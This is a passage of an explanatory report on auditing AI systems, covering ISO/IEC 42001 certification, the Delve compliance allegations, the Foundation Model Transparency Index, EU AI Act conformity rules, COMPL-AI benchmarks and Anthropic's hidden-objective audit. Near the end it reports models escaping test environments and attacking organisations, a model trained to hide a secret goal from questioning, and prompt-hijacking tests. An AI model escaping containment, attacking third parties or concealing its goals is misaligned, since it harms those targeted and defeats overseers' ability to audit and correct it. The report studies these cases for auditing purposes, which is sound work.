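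A certificate's scope can be very narrow. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), from the British certifier ISOQAR, gives a sample scope that covers only certain managers' use of one platform for checking and reporting sales and marketing data. A company with that certificate could truthfully say it was certified to ISO/IEC 42001, although the rules forbid it to imply that the certificate covers anything else.

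Microsoft was more specific, naming Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025). But the title could suggest that a certifier had approved Copilot itself. A company that wants a mark of conformity on an AI product needs a separate product certification scheme, as ISO explains in its introduction to ISO/IEC 42006.

Neither company's certificate establishes that a particular model is fair, safe or truthful. Suppose a new model answers medical questions less accurately in Hindi than in English. Its developer could remain certified if staff had identified the risk, followed the testing plan and obtained management's approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that a certificate shows that a process for handling risks has been audited, not that any particular system is safe, lawful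 or fair.

A certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. The Act has its own assessment procedures, some of which companies carry out themselves.

### What process audits add

The best argument for auditing an organisation's processes is that testing a model cannot show whether an employee who discovers a danger can delay the model's release, or whether anyone reads incident reports. A sound procedure also still applies after the developer updates the model, when earlier test results may be outdated. Because the audits recur, the certifier can check whether the company has fixed earlier failures and withdraw the certificate if it has not.

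Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and auditors experienced in governance and internal controls. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic and so has an interest in demand for such audits. She still warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope.

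Critics can reply that a certified company has met a standard it partly wrote itself, since it chooses the scope, the acceptable level of risk and many of the controls. Annual visits are also infrequent for a developer that releases a new model every few months. The company must tell its certifier about major changes to the management system, but a new model does not necessarily count as one. An organisation can also follow many safeguards and still produce a biased model, as Amsterdam did in its welfare project.

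There is little evidence on whether certified companies cause less harm. *LAAF* (2026) describes even the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified companies would not settle the question, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

One response is to keep the process audit and report separately on the system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes this for AI that controls physical equipment, such as robotaxis. The auditor's verdict on the management system stays the same, but each finding comes with a diagnosis of how much assurance the evidence provides about the AI system. Readers could then see that a company had passed the audit even though important parts of its technology remained unexamined.

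### The allegations against Delve

These arguments depend on the audit being done properly. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of helping companies obtain security reports and certificates without real checks. In *Delve*, DeepDelver alleged that the company drafted assessments and test results that independent auditors should have produced. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve is also accused of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny.

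The allegations concern ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a US form of report on a company's security and related controls. They do not concern ISO/IEC 42001, but they are still relevant because certifiers audit both ISO standards under the same general rules.

According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially identical apart from the company's name, and even contained the same grammatical errors. Auditors often use templates, so similar wording alone proves little. A much more serious allegation is that the conclusions were written before clients had described their companies.

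All 259 reports that covered a period of operation stated that there had been no security incidents. Cyber Matters considers this close to impossible, but the probability depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of one, the probability of 259 clean reports would be less than one in 500,000. If the chance were 1 per cent, as it might be for small start-ups that report only serious incidents, the probability would be about 7 per cent.

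Some customers may have relied on the reports. Corporate Compliance Insights writes that at least one public company reportedly cited a Delve report in its filings with the US securities regulator, and that large companies appear to have accepted such reports when choosing suppliers.

Accreditation offers some protection against this kind of abuse. A customer can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and check with the accreditation body that the certifier is accredited. These checks would expose a forged certificate, but not necessarily a genuine one based on invented evidence. To detect that, the accreditation body would have to examine the audit files or watch the auditors at work.

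### The NIST framework as a criterion

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations use it voluntarily, and NIST does not certify them. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary too, but an organisation that wants a certificate must meet the standard's mandatory clauses. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the two with the EU AI Act, describes the ISO standard as certifiable and focused on the organisation.

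An auditor can use the NIST framework as a criterion, but someone must first make it more precise. For example, one of its outcomes is that an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A lender could claim to have achieved this with a one-page memo. For a meaningful audit, the lender and the auditor would have to agree on a measure and a threshold. Two companies that both say they follow the framework may have chosen very different measures and thresholds.

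## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: scoring what developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only what a company tells the public, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers examine a company's internal records and publish almost nothing about them. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton started the index in 2023 to compare developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A developer's score is the number of points it earns on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each about one kind of information.

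### How a developer earns a point

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), divides the indicators into three domains. Thirty-four upstream indicators cover how the developer built the model, including its data, computing power and costs. Thirty model indicators cover the model's design, abilities, risks and release. Thirty-six downstream indicators cover who uses the model, under what rules, and how the developer monitors it after release.

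The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports, with an answer for every indicator. For the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents. They also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. People checked what it found and decided all the scores.

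Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to give an initial response. Companies could correct mistakes, clarify their answers or disclose more, and many later discussed their scores by email or in meetings. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

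One indicator on training data is whether the developer discloses the five largest publicly available datasets it used. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index, publishes the developers' answers. Its *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM earned the point by naming FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, "IBM-crawled datasets", StarCoderdata and Github Clean. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists "Not disclosed" for the same indicator, and OpenAI received no point. An outsider can look up FineWeb, but can learn from "IBM-crawled datasets" only that IBM collected the data itself.

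Another indicator concerns misuse after release, such as a disinformation campaign that uses the model. The developer must state how to report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and when and whether it will disclose the results, but it does not have to disclose any incidents. IBM earned this point for its Granite models with a policy of trying to respond to critical incidents within 48 hours "or as soon as possible". Under the policy, IBM "may" disclose these incidents, and its executives decide which are serious enough to count.

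### Comparing the three editions

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, jointly) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2026, but this was not a new edition.

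Average scores rose sharply in 2024 and then fell, but they are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their method each time. In 2023 they collected public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 companies for reports, and 14 sent one, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In these reports, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of that year's rise.

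In 2025, only seven of 23 companies sent reports. The researchers introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and left nine unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for loosely describing its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve.

The set of companies changed too. Nine appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, a drop of about 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the overall fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. The remaining 6 points could reflect stricter indicators as well as greater secrecy, and some individual scores moved much more, in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Mistral fell from 55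 to 18 after its entry changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one.

The clearest evidence of greater secrecy is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed the equivalent information in 2025. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the decline, so the examples don't establish how common it was.

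Companies within the 2025 edition are also difficult to compare. Those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the others averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company reveal facts that the researchers could not have found. But the companies that wrote reports may also be more open in general, because they scored higher even on six indicators that depend on public material, with 4.6 points compared with 3.5 for the others.

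### What developers leave out

In 2025 companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and earned 15 per cent of the available points. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models, 26 per cent for computing power and 29 per cent for the models' impact, but 69 per cent for their rules on acceptable use.

Companies have scored poorly on training data in all three editions. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing it. Commercial incentives may also explain why 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help sell the product, while only four published results of risk tests when they released the model.

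No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its published tests. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. Ten companies, including Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

No indicator covers quantitative assessments of the harm a model has caused since its release, although one gives developers a point for any quantitative assessment of the model's benefits. IBM earned that point with two customer success stories.

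### Similar totals with different gaps

Suppose two developers each score 60. Developer A discloses nothing about its training data, and developer B discloses nothing about harms.

| Topic | Points available | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: acquisition, processing and properties | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Harms: risks, model safeguards, monitoring after release and accountability | 20 | 20 | 0 |
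| Everything else | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60** | **60** |

An auditor might want to check whether each developer had permission to use its training data and whether it tested the model for discriminatory answers. Developer A has published nothing that would help the auditor check permission, and developer B has published nothing that would help check testing. The auditor can't learn this from the total scores, because only a total of 0 or 100 shows whether a developer earned a particular point.

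A developer with full marks on a topic may still have left out something important. The indicator on user data covers only the five largest sources, so developer B could earn all 20 points without mentioning medical records it took from one of its smaller products.

OpenAI and DeepSeek had similar totals, 35 and 32, but earned most of their points in different areas. OpenAI earned no points for data properties, computing power or basic information about its model, but earned 60 per cent of the points for risks and 71 per cent for monitoring after release. DeepSeek earned 75 per cent for information about its model and 44 per cent for computing power, but only 20 per cent for risks and none for monitoring. The two companies had different results on 47 of the 100 indicators, so they had only (35 + 32 − 47) / 2 = 10 points in common.

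### Disclosed, true and acceptable

The index scores only whether a company disclosed something. An auditor who uses the company's disclosures has to separate that from whether the disclosure is true and whether the practice it describes is acceptable.

For example, IBM earned a point for disclosing that it would delay a release if a model's average score was below 0.8 on AttaQ, IBM's own test of harmful responses, where higher scores are better. To check whether IBM follows this rule, an auditor would need its release records and test results, and would ideally rerun the test. IBM has published AttaQ scores in seven categories for one Granite model, ranging from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception. They average about 0.85, so the model met the threshold, according to IBM's own figures.

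Under this rule, a model that scored 0.9 in six categories and 0.3 for leaks of personal information would average 0.81 and pass. An auditor could confirm that IBM had disclosed and followed the rule and still object to releasing such a model.

IBM also earned a point for giving a third party access to its training data. IBM reported that Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, had access during an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The indicator requires the third party to be financially independent of the developer, and the researchers accepted Schellman even though companies pay their certifiers. The point shows only that IBM reported giving access, not what Schellman examined or found.

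*Silent Updates* (2026), which scores disclosures by foundation model providers, cautions that a low score reflects a lack of publicly verifiable disclosure, not misconduct. A developer that keeps its data sources secret might have licensed all of them. A developer can also earn a point by disclosing that it does not follow a practice, as IBM did by stating that it does not work with any government body to evaluate Granite after release.

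### Objections to the scoring

Every indicator is worth one point, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing risk test results. A topic's weight also depends on how many indicators the researchers divide it into. Data acquisition has 12 indicators and risks have five, but this does not mean that data acquisition is more than twice as important.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions the information should support. A copyright holder and a hospital choosing a model would give the indicators very different weights. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a broader aim of scoring "comprehensive transparency" and tracking whether developers become more or less open. The index's researchers also publish the result and reasoning for each indicator,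 so readers can apply their own weights. Publishing these details helps an auditor who reads the reports, but not someone who sees only the ranking.

A company's score can also change with the questions asked or the model assessed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU AI Act calls for. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download, received 31 of 42 points, or 74 per cent. OpenAI received 35 per cent in the transparency index, which scored its closed model o3.

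Critics can also object that the index rewards paperwork. IBM earned four of the five points for usage data, three of them for stating that it had no access to such data. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. Wan and colleagues reply that they tightened the indicators in 2025 because some earlier disclosures were not useful. For instance, a developer that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests must now publish the code and prompts.

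They also defend giving points to developers that lack some information but name who has it. This is reasonable, because an auditor who knows that a cloud provider has the energy figures knows whom to ask. But it means that IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that it disclosed 95 facts about Granite.

Companies mainly object that some secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. It also warned that details about training data could help people poison the data by planting harmful material in it.

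Wan and colleagues respond that companies can meet many indicators with rough figures or by naming only their largest sources, and can earn some points by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, which the researchers think reduced security little or not at all. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and the researchers conclude that companies differ mostly because of what they choose to disclose.

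IBM's example is weak evidence of what other developers could disclose. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more on a leading model may lose more by revealing how it built it. Confidential access for auditors, or technical proofs that keep the model secret, might suit such information better than publication. Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues state did not affect the scores. Readers can check IBM's answers against the published rules.

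### Scoring promises instead of disclosures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead scored 16 companies on whether they had kept the voluntary AI commitments the White House announced in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Four months later, OpenAI came seventh of 13 in the transparency index. These results are compatible because a company can keep its commitments without disclosing anything about its training data or computing power.

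The study comes closer to measuring conduct, but it also relied on public information. One commitment was to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they were protecting them, though they may have taken steps they did not disclose. The 2025 index found more disclosure on this subject, partly because companies published new information in response to the index.

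Wang and colleagues also found many of the commitments too vague to tell what would count as keeping them, and the White House had created no mechanism to monitor them. Companies' practices can also change after such a study. In July 2026, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that a third-party review had found leading AI companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

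## The EU AI Act: turning legal duties into records and tests

The transparency index can score only what companies choose to publish. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to disclose some of the same information, mostly to regulators and business customers rather than the public. The Act also sets requirements for AI systems themselves, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an auditor cannot measure until someone turns the requirement into records and tests.

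### High-risk systems and the new timetable

The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. It would cover the bank's lending software, hiring software like pymetrics's, and probably a welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

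The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them by sixteen months. The legislators' main reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities responsible for the Act.

| Date | What starts to apply |
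|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

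A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep selling it to private employers without ever assessing it under the Act.

The missing documents are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one aim of the postponement was to give companies access to the standards before the duties begin. The first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began only in October 2025, and in July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed.

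### Self-assessment or a notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. (The Act says "provider", which also covers a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name.) Some developers check their own systems. Others need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43*, read with the 2026 amendment, gives these routes:

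| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring, lending and welfare software | The developer's own internal control |
| Biometric systems that follow harmonised standards in full | The developer chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Biometric systems that follow no such standard, or only part of one | Notified body |
| Products under Annex I | The procedure in the product's own safety law, extended to the AI requirements |

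Until standards exist, developers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems, unless the Commission issues its own specifications instead. Once the standards are ready, developers that follow them may assess their own systems, which could reduce outside review. A public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

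Article 43 assigns high-risk systems in employment, education and public services to internal control, so Verma and colleagues overstate the role of notified bodies when they say these bodies also evaluate such systems. The Commission may extend outside review to them later, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Internal control has three parts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system also meets them, and checks that the design process and post-release monitoring match that documentation. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. This is a first-party audit, and no outsider has to read the documentation before the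 first sale.

The Act's recitals justify this arrangement on the grounds that existing certifiers have experience mainly in product safety, where the risks are different. A notified body that doesn't understand lending software would add cost and little assurance. But the software's vendor has an interest in concluding that its own product complies, and rejected loan applicants cannot see the documentation. The main safeguard is that a national authority may later ask for the documentation and impose penalties. This safeguard depends on the authorities having enough staff and expertise, and member states were late in setting them up.

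Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, with full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It may demand further evidence, and it must run adequate tests itself if the developer's tests do not satisfy it. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data are at fault, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may repeat tests on the AI system.

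A notified body may examine the trained model's parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means. It starts with documents and data and reaches the model's internals last, if at all, whereas many outside evaluators start with the model's outputs and never see the developer's documents. Starting with documents and data protects trade secrets and works well for checking where data came from. It works less well for finding hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors may miss such behaviour without access to the internals.

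### The technical file, the logs and the instructions

On either route, the main evidence is the technical file. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the developer to prepare this file before putting the system on the market, and the Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. For lending software, the file would state what the software optimises, where the training data came from, and how staff labelled and cleaned the data. It would give the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups of applicants, and the foreseeable sources of discrimination. It would also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the person responsible.

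The developer must also explain why its performance measures are appropriate and describe any trade-offs. Amsterdam, for example, would have had to record why it compared groups by the share of people wrongly flagged rather than by another measure. An auditor could then question the reasons and repeat the measurements. But Annex IV sets no threshold, so two developers could file equally complete documents for systems with very different gaps between groups.

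Measuring some of those gaps requires data on ethnicity or health, whose use EU law restricts. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The permission applies only when the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

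Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act requires specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

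The bank's software could therefore log every score without recording who reviewed each refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for conformity when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a failure to exercise oversight. This is debatable as a reading of the law, since Article 12 mentions the human reviewer only in the biometric case, but it is sound practical advice because an auditor can't check human review from a log that omits the reviewers.

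The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an audit of a full year of refusals.

The Act's main transparency rule for high-risk systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires each system to come with instructions that enable the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, known risks, human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. They must include results for specific groups only "when appropriate".

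The bank would receive these instructions, but a loan applicant would not. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, and applicants can ask the bank to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. A system can therefore meet the Act's transparency requirement while the public knows almost nothing about how well it works.

### The regime for general-purpose models

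General-purpose models have separate rules, which do not involve notified bodies or a CE mark. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*; European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires their developers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

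The technical documentation covers the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The developer must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not have to publish it. A company that scored zero for disclosing computing power in the transparency index may still have to give that figure to the AI Office.

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

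A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can fulfil these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the recitals to the 2026 amendment state that, unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore still find that a company following the code had broken the law.

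The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

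The 2026 amendment adds inspection powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. AI Office staff may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its employees and bring in outside auditors. These auditors would work for the regulator, so the company would not choose them.

### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

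The first major use of the Commission's powers may concern tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU.

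*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a 4 December Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents occurred during tests. But developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exemption covered everything a company does before release. Stanciuc reports a similar argument from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could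 amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The answer will affect how far the Commission can examine a company's safety precautions before a model's release.

### COMPL-AI: from a principle to a score

The Act sets no test scores that language models must achieve. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, was the first comprehensive attempt to translate the Act's requirements into tests for these models. The researchers grouped the requirements under the EU's ethical principles for trustworthy AI and derived technical requirements from them. They then chose a suite of existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. The suite had about 27 benchmarks, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024).

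The Act turns part of one principle, technical robustness and safety, into a duty for high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. COMPL-AI's corresponding technical requirement is resilience to cyberattacks, and one of the benchmarks for it is LLM RuLES, which Norman Mu and colleagues published in 2023.

LLM RuLES gives a model a few simple rules and then sends it user messages that may lead it to break them. In one scenario, the model has a secret key that it must not reveal to anyone without the password. A short program checks whether the key appears in the model's answer. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of cases in which the model obeys its rules, and COMPL-AI combines it with other results for the same requirement.

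When LatticeFlow released the tool in October 2024, Reuters reported scores for "prompt hijacking", in which a user's text overrides a model's instructions. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 and Mistral's 8x7B Instruct scored 0.38, but both models are long out of date.

Each step loses some of the original meaning. The legal duty also covers tampering with training data, which a conversation about a secret key does not test. A model could obey every rule in LLM RuLES and still contain a fault that someone planted during training. The duty also applies to a complete system in a particular use. A bank could protect a weak model with filters and access controls, or connect a strong model to its customer records so carelessly that an attacker could get in another way.

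*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* reports that none of the 12 models covered by COMPL-AI fully complied with the Act. This is too strong as a legal conclusion because the high-risk duties were not yet in force, the Act sets no minimum scores, and the researchers had no access to the developers' confidential records. *COMPL-AI Framework* acknowledges that developers might be able to show better compliance by giving regulators proprietary information.

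Average scores were also misleading. Claude 3 Opus had the highest, 0.89, according to Reuters, and the models from the main developers all averaged at least 0.75. But an average can hide one very poor result, as with IBM's rule for delaying releases, and the Act does not let a developer make up for poor security with good accuracy.

The suite had no technical benchmark for human agency and oversight, which is unsurprising because an auditor needs a control check for that rather than a set of questions for the model. The researchers considered the benchmarks for some other requirements inadequate and called for deeper testing of each.

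In 2025 Matteo Prandi and colleagues examined what such suites leave out. They used a language model to sort nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. They found many questions about hallucination and reliability, but none about self-replication or evading human oversight. Combining existing benchmarks would therefore leave some of the most serious risks untested.

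Other researchers assess documents instead of testing models. Also in 2025, Bill Marino and colleagues had legal experts rate 120 invented excerpts from technical files for compliance with specific articles of the Act, then compared their ratings with those of language models. MÖVE, the German public-sector benchmark, scores documentation too. These approaches are closer to what a notified body does with a technical file, but a well-written file can describe a system inaccurately.

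### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Fairness and harmlessness are constructs, which cannot be observed directly the way a person's height can. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if validity is low.

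The reviewers found that about half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas such as reasoning or harmlessness without clearly defining them. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. The reviewers recommend that designers define the property being tested, explain how the tasks represent it and report the uncertainty of the results. For an auditor, the missing definitions are the more serious fault, since nobody can judge whether a test of "harmlessness" supports a legal claim without knowing which harms it covers.

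Statistics can provide some evidence of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity), and their results should differ from those of tests of other properties (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model:

score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ + λⱼ*F* + error

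Here *F* is a model's unobserved level of the property, *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the test is, and λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on the property. If the scores and *F* are standardized and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two fairness tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. If the correlation is only 0.10 and the first test has a λ of 0.9, the second has a λ of about 0.11 and hardly measures the same property.

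Tests that agree may still share a flaw. Three fairness tests, for example, might agree only because each uses long, complicated questions that more capable models understand better. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general abilities. On such a benchmark, a developer could appear to have made a model safer when it had only made the model more capable.

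Training on the test questions can also raise a score. Suppose a model would answer 60 per cent of a 1,000-question test correctly if all the questions were new to it. If 300 of them appeared in its training data and it answers 95 per cent of those correctly, its score rises to 70.5 per cent. An auditor could write new questions and keep them secret, but then outsiders could not check their quality. Secrecy would also not help against a model that detects a test and changes its behaviour.

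Older tests become saturated when nearly every model gets nearly every question right. Suppose one model answers 490 of 500 questions correctly, and a second answers those 490 and five more. If the models were equally good, and each of those five questions was equally likely to favour either one, all five would favour the same model one time in sixteen, so the result is too weak to rank them. Saturation matters less if the test serves as a minimum standard, because every model is meant to pass and a failure would still be informative.

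Defenders of shared benchmarks can reply that even an imperfect test allows comparison. If each developer chooses its own questions, a regulator cannot tell whether a model scored higher because it is better or because its test was easier. A common test with published methods removes that uncertainty, and others can repeat it. A flaw that raises every score by the same amount does not change the differences between models.

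This is a good reason to keep shared tests, but their flaws often affect models unequally. One developer may have trained on the questions, or the format may suit one model better. Even a fair comparison can show only that one model follows simple rules more often than another, not that either is secure enough for a bank. An auditor who sees a score of 0.42 on rule-following has good reason to investigate how the bank protects its system. If the score is 0.95, the auditor still needs the technical file, in which the developer must explain why it considers that measure appropriate for lending.

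## An audit experiment with a hidden goal

COMPL-AI's benchmarks can reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes an experiment in which the auditors did not know what they were looking for. The researchers had trained a model to pursue a particular goal and keep it secret. Three of four teams found the goal, and the team that failed was the only one limited to the model's outputs.

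### Four teams and one model

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers, reports that the team trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models. These models grade answers during training in place of people. The team also taught Claude that these graders had 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. Further training taught Claude not to reveal its goal when questioned. The project took several months.

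Four teams of researchers then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth could only send the model queries and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, said that such audits take people a few days.

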